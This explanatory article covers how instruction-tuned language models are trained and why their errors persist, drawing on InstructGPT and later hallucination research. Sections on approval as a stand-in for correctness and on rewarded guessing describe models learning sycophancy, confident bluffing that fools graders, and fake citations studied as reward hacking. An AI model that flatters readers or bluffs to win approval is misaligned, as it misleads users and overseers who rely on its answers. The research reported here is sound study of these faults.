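# Instruction-tuned language models and why people are told to check their output

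## How a base model is turned into an instruction-tuned one

An instruction-tuned language model is a program that responds to requests in ordinary language, such as requests to summarize a report, draft a letter or explain a line of code. Developers make one in two stages. They first train a *base model* solely to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Then they train it further, on far less material, to treat a piece of text as a request and answer it. This second stage is called *instruction tuning*. The resulting *tuned model* usually has "instruct" or "chat" in its name, and is the kind of model people use in chatbots.

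Tuning makes a model much more useful without making it reliable. A tuned model can give a false answer in the same helpful tone as a true one, and the companies that offer such models ask users to check the output. It therefore matters to users how tuning changes a model's errors and how well a person can catch them.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the run and repeats the step. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its *parameters*) so that the token which really came next in the training text gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the quantity to minimize, the *loss*, is

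$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

If the model gave the real next token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts the text, so predicting a widespread mistake can lower it just as predicting a fact can.

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so a person who wants it to do a task has to write the opening of a document whose natural continuation is the desired result. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes illustrative prompts that show how awkward this was with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. To get a simple summary, someone would write that a second grader had asked what a passage meant, paste the passage, and stop in the middle of a sentence introducing the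 plain version. With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues' tuned version of GPT-3, they could just ask for a summary for a second-grade student.

One of Ouyang and colleagues' test prompts asks for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 responded with the next step of the recipe, which was to bake, uncovered, at 350° for 20 to 25 minutes. This is an excellent continuation of the recipe but useless as an answer. InstructGPT also began with the baking step, but then gave a proper list that included eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and a quarter cup of ketchup. The recipe gives none of those three quantities, and a contractor who answered the prompt by hand listed the nine ingredients without any. A person could shop from InstructGPT's list, but those quantities are *hallucinations*, plausible statements that are false or have no support in the source the model received.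 Ouyang and colleagues chose this prompt and four others out of fifteen to show a range of tasks, but they did not choose among the outputs.

Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a 6-year-old, GPT-3 might turn to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Leike explained, "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

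### The training steps

InstructGPT went through three steps, and later methods are easiest to understand as changes to them.

The first is supervised training on examples. A person writes a good response to a prompt, and the model learns to predict that response. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, write the instruction as tokens $I_1, \dots, I_m$ and the response as $C_1, \dots, C_n$. The usual loss is then

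$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(C_j \mid I_1, \dots, I_m, C_1, \dots, C_{j-1}).$$

This step also trains the model to predict the next token, but the loss is summed only over the response. In the zucchini example, the recipe and the request serve as context, and only the tokens of the contractor's nine-item list count toward the loss.

For the second step, people compare outputs. OpenAI's contractors saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. From these pairs OpenAI trained a *reward model*, which assigns a number $r_\theta(x, y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. With $y_w$ for the response the contractor preferred, $y_l$ for the other one, and $K$ for the number of responses ranked, the loss is

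$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x, y_w, y_l)} \left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right].$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the rater prefers the first response. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The scores therefore predict raters' choices, so an error that raters regularly overlook does not lower a response's score.

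The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Together with the reward model this makes up *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues maximized

$$E_{(x,y)}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x \sim \text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right],$$

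where $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after the supervised step and $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ the one now in training. The middle term is a penalty for drift. It is there because the reward model is only an approximation, and a model that optimizes hard against it can end up with text that scores well and that no rater would like. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02, so a response that has become a thousand times as likely as it was under the supervised model loses about 0.14 points of reward. With no penalty at all, or with one a hundred times larger, human ratings of the output were poor. The last term keeps up some of the old next-token training on ordinary text, for a reason that InstructGPT's test scores make plain.

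Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, gets rid of both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. If one drops the last term of the objective, the best possible model satisfies a simple relation: the reward equals $\beta \log (\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus an amount that depends only on the prompt, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the starting model. Put this into the pairwise loss above and the prompt's amount cancels, which leaves

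$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

A developer can minimize this directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The information still comes from people's choices.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces raters' choices with an automatic test. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs the code the model has written, and rewards the model accordingly. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to the approach in January 2025 with R1, a model whose parameters anyone can download. The method needs tasks where a program can recognize a correct result, and nobody has such a test for a biography or a summary of a legal dispute.

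### What the term covers

Writers use "instruction tuning" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it means only the supervised step. Shi and colleagues use it this way, as do Shi's doctoral thesis, *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), and the Stanford survey by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), which both treat preference learning as a separate method. In the broad sense, it also includes training on human preferences. *Post-training* is the usual name for the whole sequence that follows the base model, which today often combines supervised examples, preference training and checkable tasks. People who compare a base model with its published "instruct" version are normally seeing the result of that whole sequence, so a finding about the supervised step alone may not hold for the finished product.

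All of these methods use a *chat template*, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's words stop and the reply should start. The markers are needed because a tuned model still continues a single run of text. Typically, one marker opens the user's turn and another opens the assistant's. During training, the developer wraps each example in these markers. In use, the chat software wraps the user's message in the same way, out of the user's sight, and ends with the marker for the assistant's turn. The model continues from there. Before templates became standard, people set up the conversation in words. One illustrative prompt in Ouyang and colleagues' paper opens by announcing a conversation with a helpful, creative, clever and very friendly AI assistant, and labels the lines "Human" and "AI". Templates also complicate comparisons, since a tuned model that receives a question without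 its template is working outside the format it trained on.

### From FLAN and T0 to InstructGPT

The supervised approach came to prominence in 2021 with FLAN, from Google, and T0, from the BigScience research collaboration. Both projects added plain-language instructions to existing datasets for language tasks, such as answering questions or classifying reviews. According to Ouyang and colleagues, studies of this approach consistently find that models tuned on many such tasks do better on tasks that the tuning data left out. Training with human feedback developed separately. Researchers first used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and later to train models that summarize text. InstructGPT applied it to the full mix of requests from OpenAI's customers.

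That mixture came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try an earlier tuned model. The very first prompts had to come from contractors, because users of GPT-3 seldom wrote requests. Ouyang and colleagues give these sizes for the training data:

| Step | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
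| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing how they handled sensitive material and how closely their rankings matched the researchers'. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. More than 96% of the data was in English. Two contractors who ranked the same outputs agreed about 73% of the time, but to save money, OpenAI had only one contractor rank the outputs in most comparisons. The reward model predicted the choices of the contractors whose rankings it was trained on with 72% accuracy and those of other contractors with 70% accuracy, close to the rate at which contractors agreed with each other.

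OpenAI told these contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first during training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse. As a result, InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings in which a helpful answer could rank above a more accurate one.

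The main measure was which model's output raters preferred. They preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Better prompting narrowed the gap. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an introductory text that would get GPT-3 to answer questions, and with the best text placed before every prompt, raters preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Contractors who had produced no training data showed similar preferences. The result also held for prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which matters because prompts written for a tuned model put a base model at a disadvantage.

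OpenAI also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of the FLAN and T0 collections. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of tasks. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

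These figures all measure preference, which mixes accuracy with everything else a reader likes in an answer. Raters also checked separately for made-up information on tasks where the response should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarizing a supplied article. They found it in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. That is a large gain, but about one such answer in five still contained something the source lacked. This count doesn't cover questions a model has to answer from memory. For those, Ouyang and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. In their introduction, they report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the detailed results, they call the improvements, as judged by human evaluators, "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model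 did slightly worse than its GPT-3 counterpart. The cautious version seems the better one to remember, since they also acknowledge that the automatic scores had overstated the gain.

Some abilities got worse. The next table gives Ouyang and colleagues' scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD tests answering questions about a paragraph, including some that can't be answered from it. DROP tests reasoning over a passage, often with numbers. HellaSwag tests choosing the most plausible ending to a description.

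| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | The same, with ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The last column is the model that Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT. The final term of its objective adds next-token training on ordinary text to reverse the losses on these benchmarks. It raised the HellaSwag score above its original level, recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation, and did little for DROP. With worked examples in the prompt, SQuAD recovered completely and DROP almost completely. F1 and BLEU both measure overlap with a reference answer, so a correct response that is worded differently also loses points, and I would not read the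 whole drop as lost skill.

Shi and colleagues found a similar drop in performance with a newer model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, which Meta released in 2023. Supervised tuning on 2,996 examples lowered its average score on 18 standard tasks from 49.3 to 46.6. When they also counted the instruction's tokens in the loss, the average was 49.0.

OpenAI calls such losses an "alignment tax". The company's 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, also argues that tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts. Tuning took less than 2% of the computation and data used in the original training, which leaves limited room for teaching the model anything new. On this view, a tuned model has largely the same knowledge and gaps as its base model, and tuning mainly changes how it uses that knowledge.

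In one example of the mistakes they published, Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 produced a mock-mystical dialogue about tasting the essence of enlightenment, which readers are unlikely to mistake for information. InstructGPT's reply also treated the premise as true, but it reads like a balanced explanation, in which "some experts believe" that eating a sock helps the brain out of its altered state. The reply mentions only near the end that there is no hard scientific evidence. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT makes this kind of mistake because its training data had too few prompts with false premises.

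They also found the opposite fault, excessive hedging. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, and listed the factors involved before saying that the pumpkin would likely be destroyed. They suspect this happened because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain things, and the reward model may have learned to favor hedging in general. Neither reply helps a reader much in judging how far to trust it, since InstructGPT wrote fluently about nonsense but hedged about something fairly obvious.

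In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API, using updated versions trained with a slightly different method. OpenAI said in its announcement that the models still made up facts, among other faults.

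## What the training objectives predict about errors

InstructGPT still made up facts after tuning. The training objectives partly explain why, because none of them contains a term for truth. One can work out what a model would do if it met each objective perfectly, and the results suggest where false statements come from and which of them tuning should remove.

### Errors from error-free text

Mistakes in the training text explain some errors, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model would make errors even if every document were correct. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

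Their proof links writing statements to sorting them. Take all plausible statements and split them into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Now make a pile in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can sort this pile: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and reject it otherwise. Write $\text{err}$ for the share of the model's own output that is wrong and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") for the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. Then

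$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Sorting can go wrong in two ways, and each forces errors in the output. If the model accepts an error, it writes that error with probability above $1/|E|$, while the same error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the pile, which gives the factor of 2. If the model rejects valid statements, it gives low probability to statements that the training text contains. A model that matches the text overall must put about as much probability below the threshold as the text does. Valid statements below the threshold can have a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, since each gets at most $1/|E|$, and the rest falls on errors.

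The term $\delta$ measures how far the model departs from that overall match, which is a weak form of miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small in a base model. If the model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, rescaling that probability would lower the next-token loss, so training should already have corrected it.

Birthdays show the bound at work. They follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. For questions of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that with 99% probability

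$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $|E_c|$ the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and $\text{sr}$ the share of examples whose question turns up with an answer exactly once. With 100 million examples, a fifth of them of this kind, the middle terms subtract about half a point and one and a half points. The model should then get at least 18% of such questions wrong, less $\delta$.

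The bound rests on an estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, that the share of a sample that occurs only once is roughly the chance that the next draw will be something new. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear once, about a fifth of the next ones will belong to people the sample lacks, and the model can only guess those birthdays. The bound therefore concerns facts missing from the sample, and a model may perfectly recall the facts it saw once. Facts that recur constantly, such as the capitals of countries, cause little trouble.

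"Valid" has a narrow meaning in this line of work. *Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is anything the source of the documents could contain. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the documents contain no errors, so a false statement cannot have come from them. Real text does contain errors, so they expect real error rates to be higher.

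A model can avoid the bound by answering fewer questions. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, so they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". The program has a large $\delta$ because it isn't built to match the training text, and tuning can also make a model match that text less closely.

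A developer can make a model hallucinate less, but the model will then leave more questions unanswered. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) proves that, for some formally defined problems, a system can avoid every false answer by abstaining but may have to restrict sharply what it answers. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) derives a similar trade-off from limited memory. At a fixed memory size, a model that accepts fewer false claims must forget or withhold more true ones.

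### Why guessing pays on a test

Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests push developers toward models that guess rather than admit uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has confidence $c$ in its best guess, guessing earns $c$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher at any confidence above zero. Web search does not change this, because guessing still scores higher on average when the search finds no answer.

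They propose to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and to state this in the question. The expected score of an answer is then

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $c > t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2, a slip). These are the expected scores of an answer, against 0 for abstaining:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | At 50% confidence | At 75% | At 90% |
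|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4.00 | −1.50 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

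Developers do not usually train models on benchmark scores, however, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the paper, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The peer-reviewed version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), argues that developers still effectively optimize scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Its example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong, yet it scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

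They also tried a simple remedy on four 2025 models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary grading this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the models scored higher with the remedy than without it at every error penalty in the table. With no penalty, where the instructions rule out abstaining, the model picked the better of its two answers. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

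The experiment shows that grading can decide which system looks better, but it doesn't show how far grading shaped the habits of these four models. What developers choose to publish gives some indirect support for the idea that it did shape them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked through reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.

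### Demonstrations of facts the model lacks

Supervised tuning may encourage guessing more directly. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, made this case in a public lecture in April 2023, which Berkeley News released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder reported his view that one kind of hallucination is "pattern completion behavior", in which the model fails to express its own uncertainty. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) spelled out the reasoning that month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He considers only questions that the model must answer from what it has learned, leaving out creative requests and requests about a supplied text.

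When a demonstration correctly answers a factual question, a model that has already learned the fact learns to give it when asked. A model that lacks the fact may memorize this one answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may learn to give a specific answer to any question of this form, whether or not it has learned the relevant fact. The developer can't sort the demonstrations beforehand because nobody has a list of the facts the model has learned.

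The supervised loss favors guessing over abstaining when every demonstration contains an answer. Suppose a demonstration gives someone's birthday and the model has no idea of the date. Spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of 5.9. If it put half its probability on "I don't know" instead, each date would get half as much and the loss would rise to 6.6.

Conversely, if the demonstrator writes "I don't know" about a fact the model has already learned, the model learns to withhold it. Goldberg expected both faults in public models trained to copy ChatGPT's answers, since their base models would have learned a different set of facts from ChatGPT's.

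Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds", which seems too strong. It depends on whether a model tuned on unfamiliar facts learns those facts or learns to assert things it doesn't know, and that is an empirical question. Readers commenting on the post pointed out that tuning normally updates all of a model's parameters, so it might simply add the missing knowledge, as pre-training does. Goldberg's distinction offers a partial answer, because memorizing one birthday doesn't teach a model the birthdays outside the tuning data. Later experiments with new facts tested this step of the argument directly.

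Another commenter objected that the supervised version of InstructGPT made up information less often than either GPT-3 or the versions trained with RLHF. But Ouyang and colleagues counted this only in answers based on a supplied text, where Goldberg also expects supervised training to work well.

Goldberg proposes reinforcement learning as a remedy. The model produces its own answers, and because invented ones tend to be wrong and score badly, training gradually teaches it to answer from its internal knowledge or abstain. Abstaining can't be rewarded if the model never does it, so he suggests first using a few demonstrations to teach it to write "I don't know". He would then give a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer, though he warns that the model might start to abstain too much. This scheme is close to the scoring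 rule of Kalai and colleagues, and it works only if whoever scores the answers can recognize invented ones.

### What the drift penalty does to confidence and variety

RLHF balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For one prompt, and leaving out the term for ordinary text, the task is to choose the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

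where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and the probabilities must add up to 1. The solution is a standard one, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative for each response to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

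Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

with $Z$ as the constant that makes the total 1. The best model under this objective is thus the starting model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, A's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, raising them from 1.5:1 to about 11:1. The model then gives A about 92% of the time and B about 8%.

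With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a reward gap of only 0.1 in favor of A multiplies the odds of A by $e^{5}$, about 148, and turns 60/40 into 99.6/0.4. A gap of 0.1 means that the reward model predicts raters will prefer A 52.5% of the time. The language model can therefore become almost certain to give an answer that raters would barely prefer. Actual training may stop well short of this optimum, and in InstructGPT the term for ordinary text also pulled against it.

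How tuning affects a model's confidence depends largely on what the reward tracks. For example, the starting model may be well calibrated on a large set of questions like this one, giving its favorite answer a probability of 60% and the other answer 40%, with each right that often. If it picks between them in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time. If the reward is always 1 higher for the favorite, the tuned model picks the favorite 92% of the time and is right 58% of the time. Its accuracy has risen, but it now gives a 92% probability to an answer that is right only 60% of the time. If the reward were instead 1 higher for the correct answer, the same reweighting would raise accuracy to about 88%. The objective has no term that keeps probabilities in line with the facts, so the calibration that next-token training encourages can disappear while test scores improve. Sanz-Guerrero and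 von der Wense describe the same combination of better scores and worse calibration in published measurements.

The formula preserves more variety than one might expect. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions, so a 60/40 split between two equally good openings for a letter would stay 60/40. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that any answer the starting model could produce keeps a probability above zero, but that probability may be far too small for a user ever to see the answer. Exact ties are also rare when a reward model scores whole paragraphs. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), on image generators, describes how lowering $\beta$ turns minor differences in reward into very large gaps in probability.

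Training often narrows a model's output more than the formula requires. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews cases in which models settled on a few outcomes even though others earned as much reward. One likely reason is that the model learns from its own samples. Once one kind of answer becomes more likely, the model produces more of it, and the penalty acts only on answers the model still produces.

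A heavier penalty helps on some tasks and hurts on others. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports results for a half-billion-parameter model trained on several checkable tasks with $\beta$ at 0.3. On PantryPlan, the penalty preserved nearly all the variety, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 83% of problems, against 80% for a rival method that retrains the model on correct solutions it found earlier. On MathIR, the success rate by the same measure was 21%, against 82% for the rival. Developers who raise the penalty to get varied answers therefore can't assume the model will still solve the problems.

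### Approval as a stand-in for correctness

Under the reweighting formula, the effect of tuning on errors depends on which answers raters prefer. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 80% of the time. If raters cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, they will choose each half the time, the reward gap will be zero, and 20% of the answers will still be wrong after tuning. If raters recognize the error and prefer the right answer 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1, and with $\beta$ at 0.5 the share of wrong answers falls to about 3%. If they instead prefer the wrong answer 73% of the time, because it sounds more assured or suits the reader's opinions, the share rises to 65%.

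Preference training can remove errors that raters notice, leave those they miss, and increase those they like. This fits its mixed record. Kalai and colleagues credit it with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which a careful rater can look up. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense link it to sycophancy, where an answer sacrifices accuracy to please the reader. Later experiments with misled raters examined this harmful effect more closely.

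Automatic graders can have the same weakness. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, four of which use a language model to mark the answers, and they warn that the model may occasionally mark a bluff as correct.

When a program checks answers during training, a wrong answer scores no higher for sounding confident, so the problem of approval largely disappears for that task. But if the program gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, it rewards guessing. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. The objection that benchmarks are not the training signal doesn't apply here, because the right-or-wrong grading happens during training itself. Developers can avoid rewarding guesses like this by subtracting points for wrong answers.

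These formulas do not establish how large the effects are. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the work with Kalai as "entirely theoretical". Predicting a tuned model's error rate would require knowing its $\delta$ after tuning, the reward gaps between its right and wrong answers, and how close training came to the optimum. Even whether errors increase or decrease overall depends on how many of them raters could see. It is also hard to tell whether an error comes from ignorance or incentive, since both lead to a confident false answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them empirically. Its pre-registered study tries to do so by comparing obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally unable to supply the fact in both, but an honest answer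 looks different.

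## Base and tuned models compared on the same tasks

Researchers can measure how much tuning changes a model's errors by giving the same questions to a base model and to the tuned model made from it.

### What a paired comparison can isolate

The base and tuned versions of a model share an architecture and pre-training, so these can't explain a difference in their scores, but tuning can, and so can any difference in how the researcher tests them. A base model given only a question may continue with more questions, so researchers usually show it some solved examples first. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, prompted for the area of Vygozero, a lake in Russia, with sentences giving the areas of other lakes, followed by "The total area of Vygozero is". Researchers can ask a tuned model the question directly, inside its chat template.

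*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) calls a direct comparison of base and tuned models' scores unfair, because a base model is given only a few examples of a task, while the tuned model may have trained on many similar ones. The paper looks mainly at whether the two versions succeed on the same tasks.

Khalil and Mourad separated the prompt from the tuning by also giving the tuned model the base model's prompt. They asked for the areas of 100 places, sampled 8 to 12 answers to each question, and counted the most frequent answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure. These are the percentages correct:

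| Model | Base, sentence to complete | Tuned, same sentence | Tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 32 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 | 58 | 59 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 64 | 64 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 71 | 66 | 63 |

For Gemma 3 27B, switching the prompt changes the tuned model's score by one point, while switching from the base to the tuned model under the same prompt lowers the score by 30. The prompt therefore can't explain the loss. All the scores are slightly too high, because each is for the best of several wordings, chosen on the same 100 questions used for scoring.

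The comparison still doesn't show which part of the tuning caused the drop, because comparing a base model with its tuned version measures only the combined effect of all the post-training steps. The tuning method clearly matters, since Google made both 27B models in the table, and one lost 8 points after tuning while the other lost about 30.

Outsiders can run these tests only if the developer releases both versions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) could not include Phi-4 in its comparison because Microsoft had withheld the base model over safety concerns. The companies behind the leading chatbots rarely publish base versions of their best models, so the evidence comes from open models, many of them small or a few years old.

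### Recall of facts

The areas were a trial run for a contest in which models had to answer 475 questions of six kinds from memory. If $S$ is the set of answers a model gives, $G$ the correct set and $T$ the number of matches, the score for a question is

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{|S| + |G|}.$$

About a fifth of the questions had no answer, such as one asking in which city a living person died. On those questions, an empty reply scored 1 and any guess scored 0.

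Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.684 as a base model and 0.568 as a tuned one. The gap was 0.20 for areas and 0.16 for the capacities of venues, but only 0.01 for the countries that border a given country, where both versions scored about 0.95. Tuning thus lowered scores much more on exact figures than on facts that appear in every atlas. However, these scores also reflect how each model was used. Khalil and Mourad sampled the base model 64 to 256 times per question and kept only answers that recurred, which people don't normally do. They gave the tuned model worked examples and extra yes-or-no checks to make it a strong point of comparison.

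The researchers conclude from the trial run that the tuned Gemma model "forgot facts it learned". The base model gave the correct area in at least one sample for 95% of the questions, compared with 69% for the tuned model. "Forgot" may be too strong, because the tuned model's parameters could still hold an answer that has become too rare to show up in a dozen samples. A person using the tuned model would miss the fact in either case.

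### Mathematics and medical calculations

Several results that favor base models come from Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*. They compared eight pairs, from 0.6 billion parameters to a trillion. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they report these percentages solved:

| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
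|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples, the larger base models appear to be far ahead, but the base and tuned versions made their attempts differently. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 20 attempts was correct, a measure called Pass@20. For a base model, Munjal and colleagues took the 20 most likely first tokens and continued from each, so every attempt began differently. For a tuned model, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05, at which a model nearly always picks its most likely token, so the attempts would mostly be the same.

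This matters a great deal for Pass@20. If each attempt is independently right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of 20 is right is

$$1 - (1-p)^{20}.$$

A model that is right on 20% of its varied attempts at each problem would score about 99%. One that gives the same answer every time and is right on 60% of problems would score 60%, although a person who asks only once would be much more likely to get a right answer from it.

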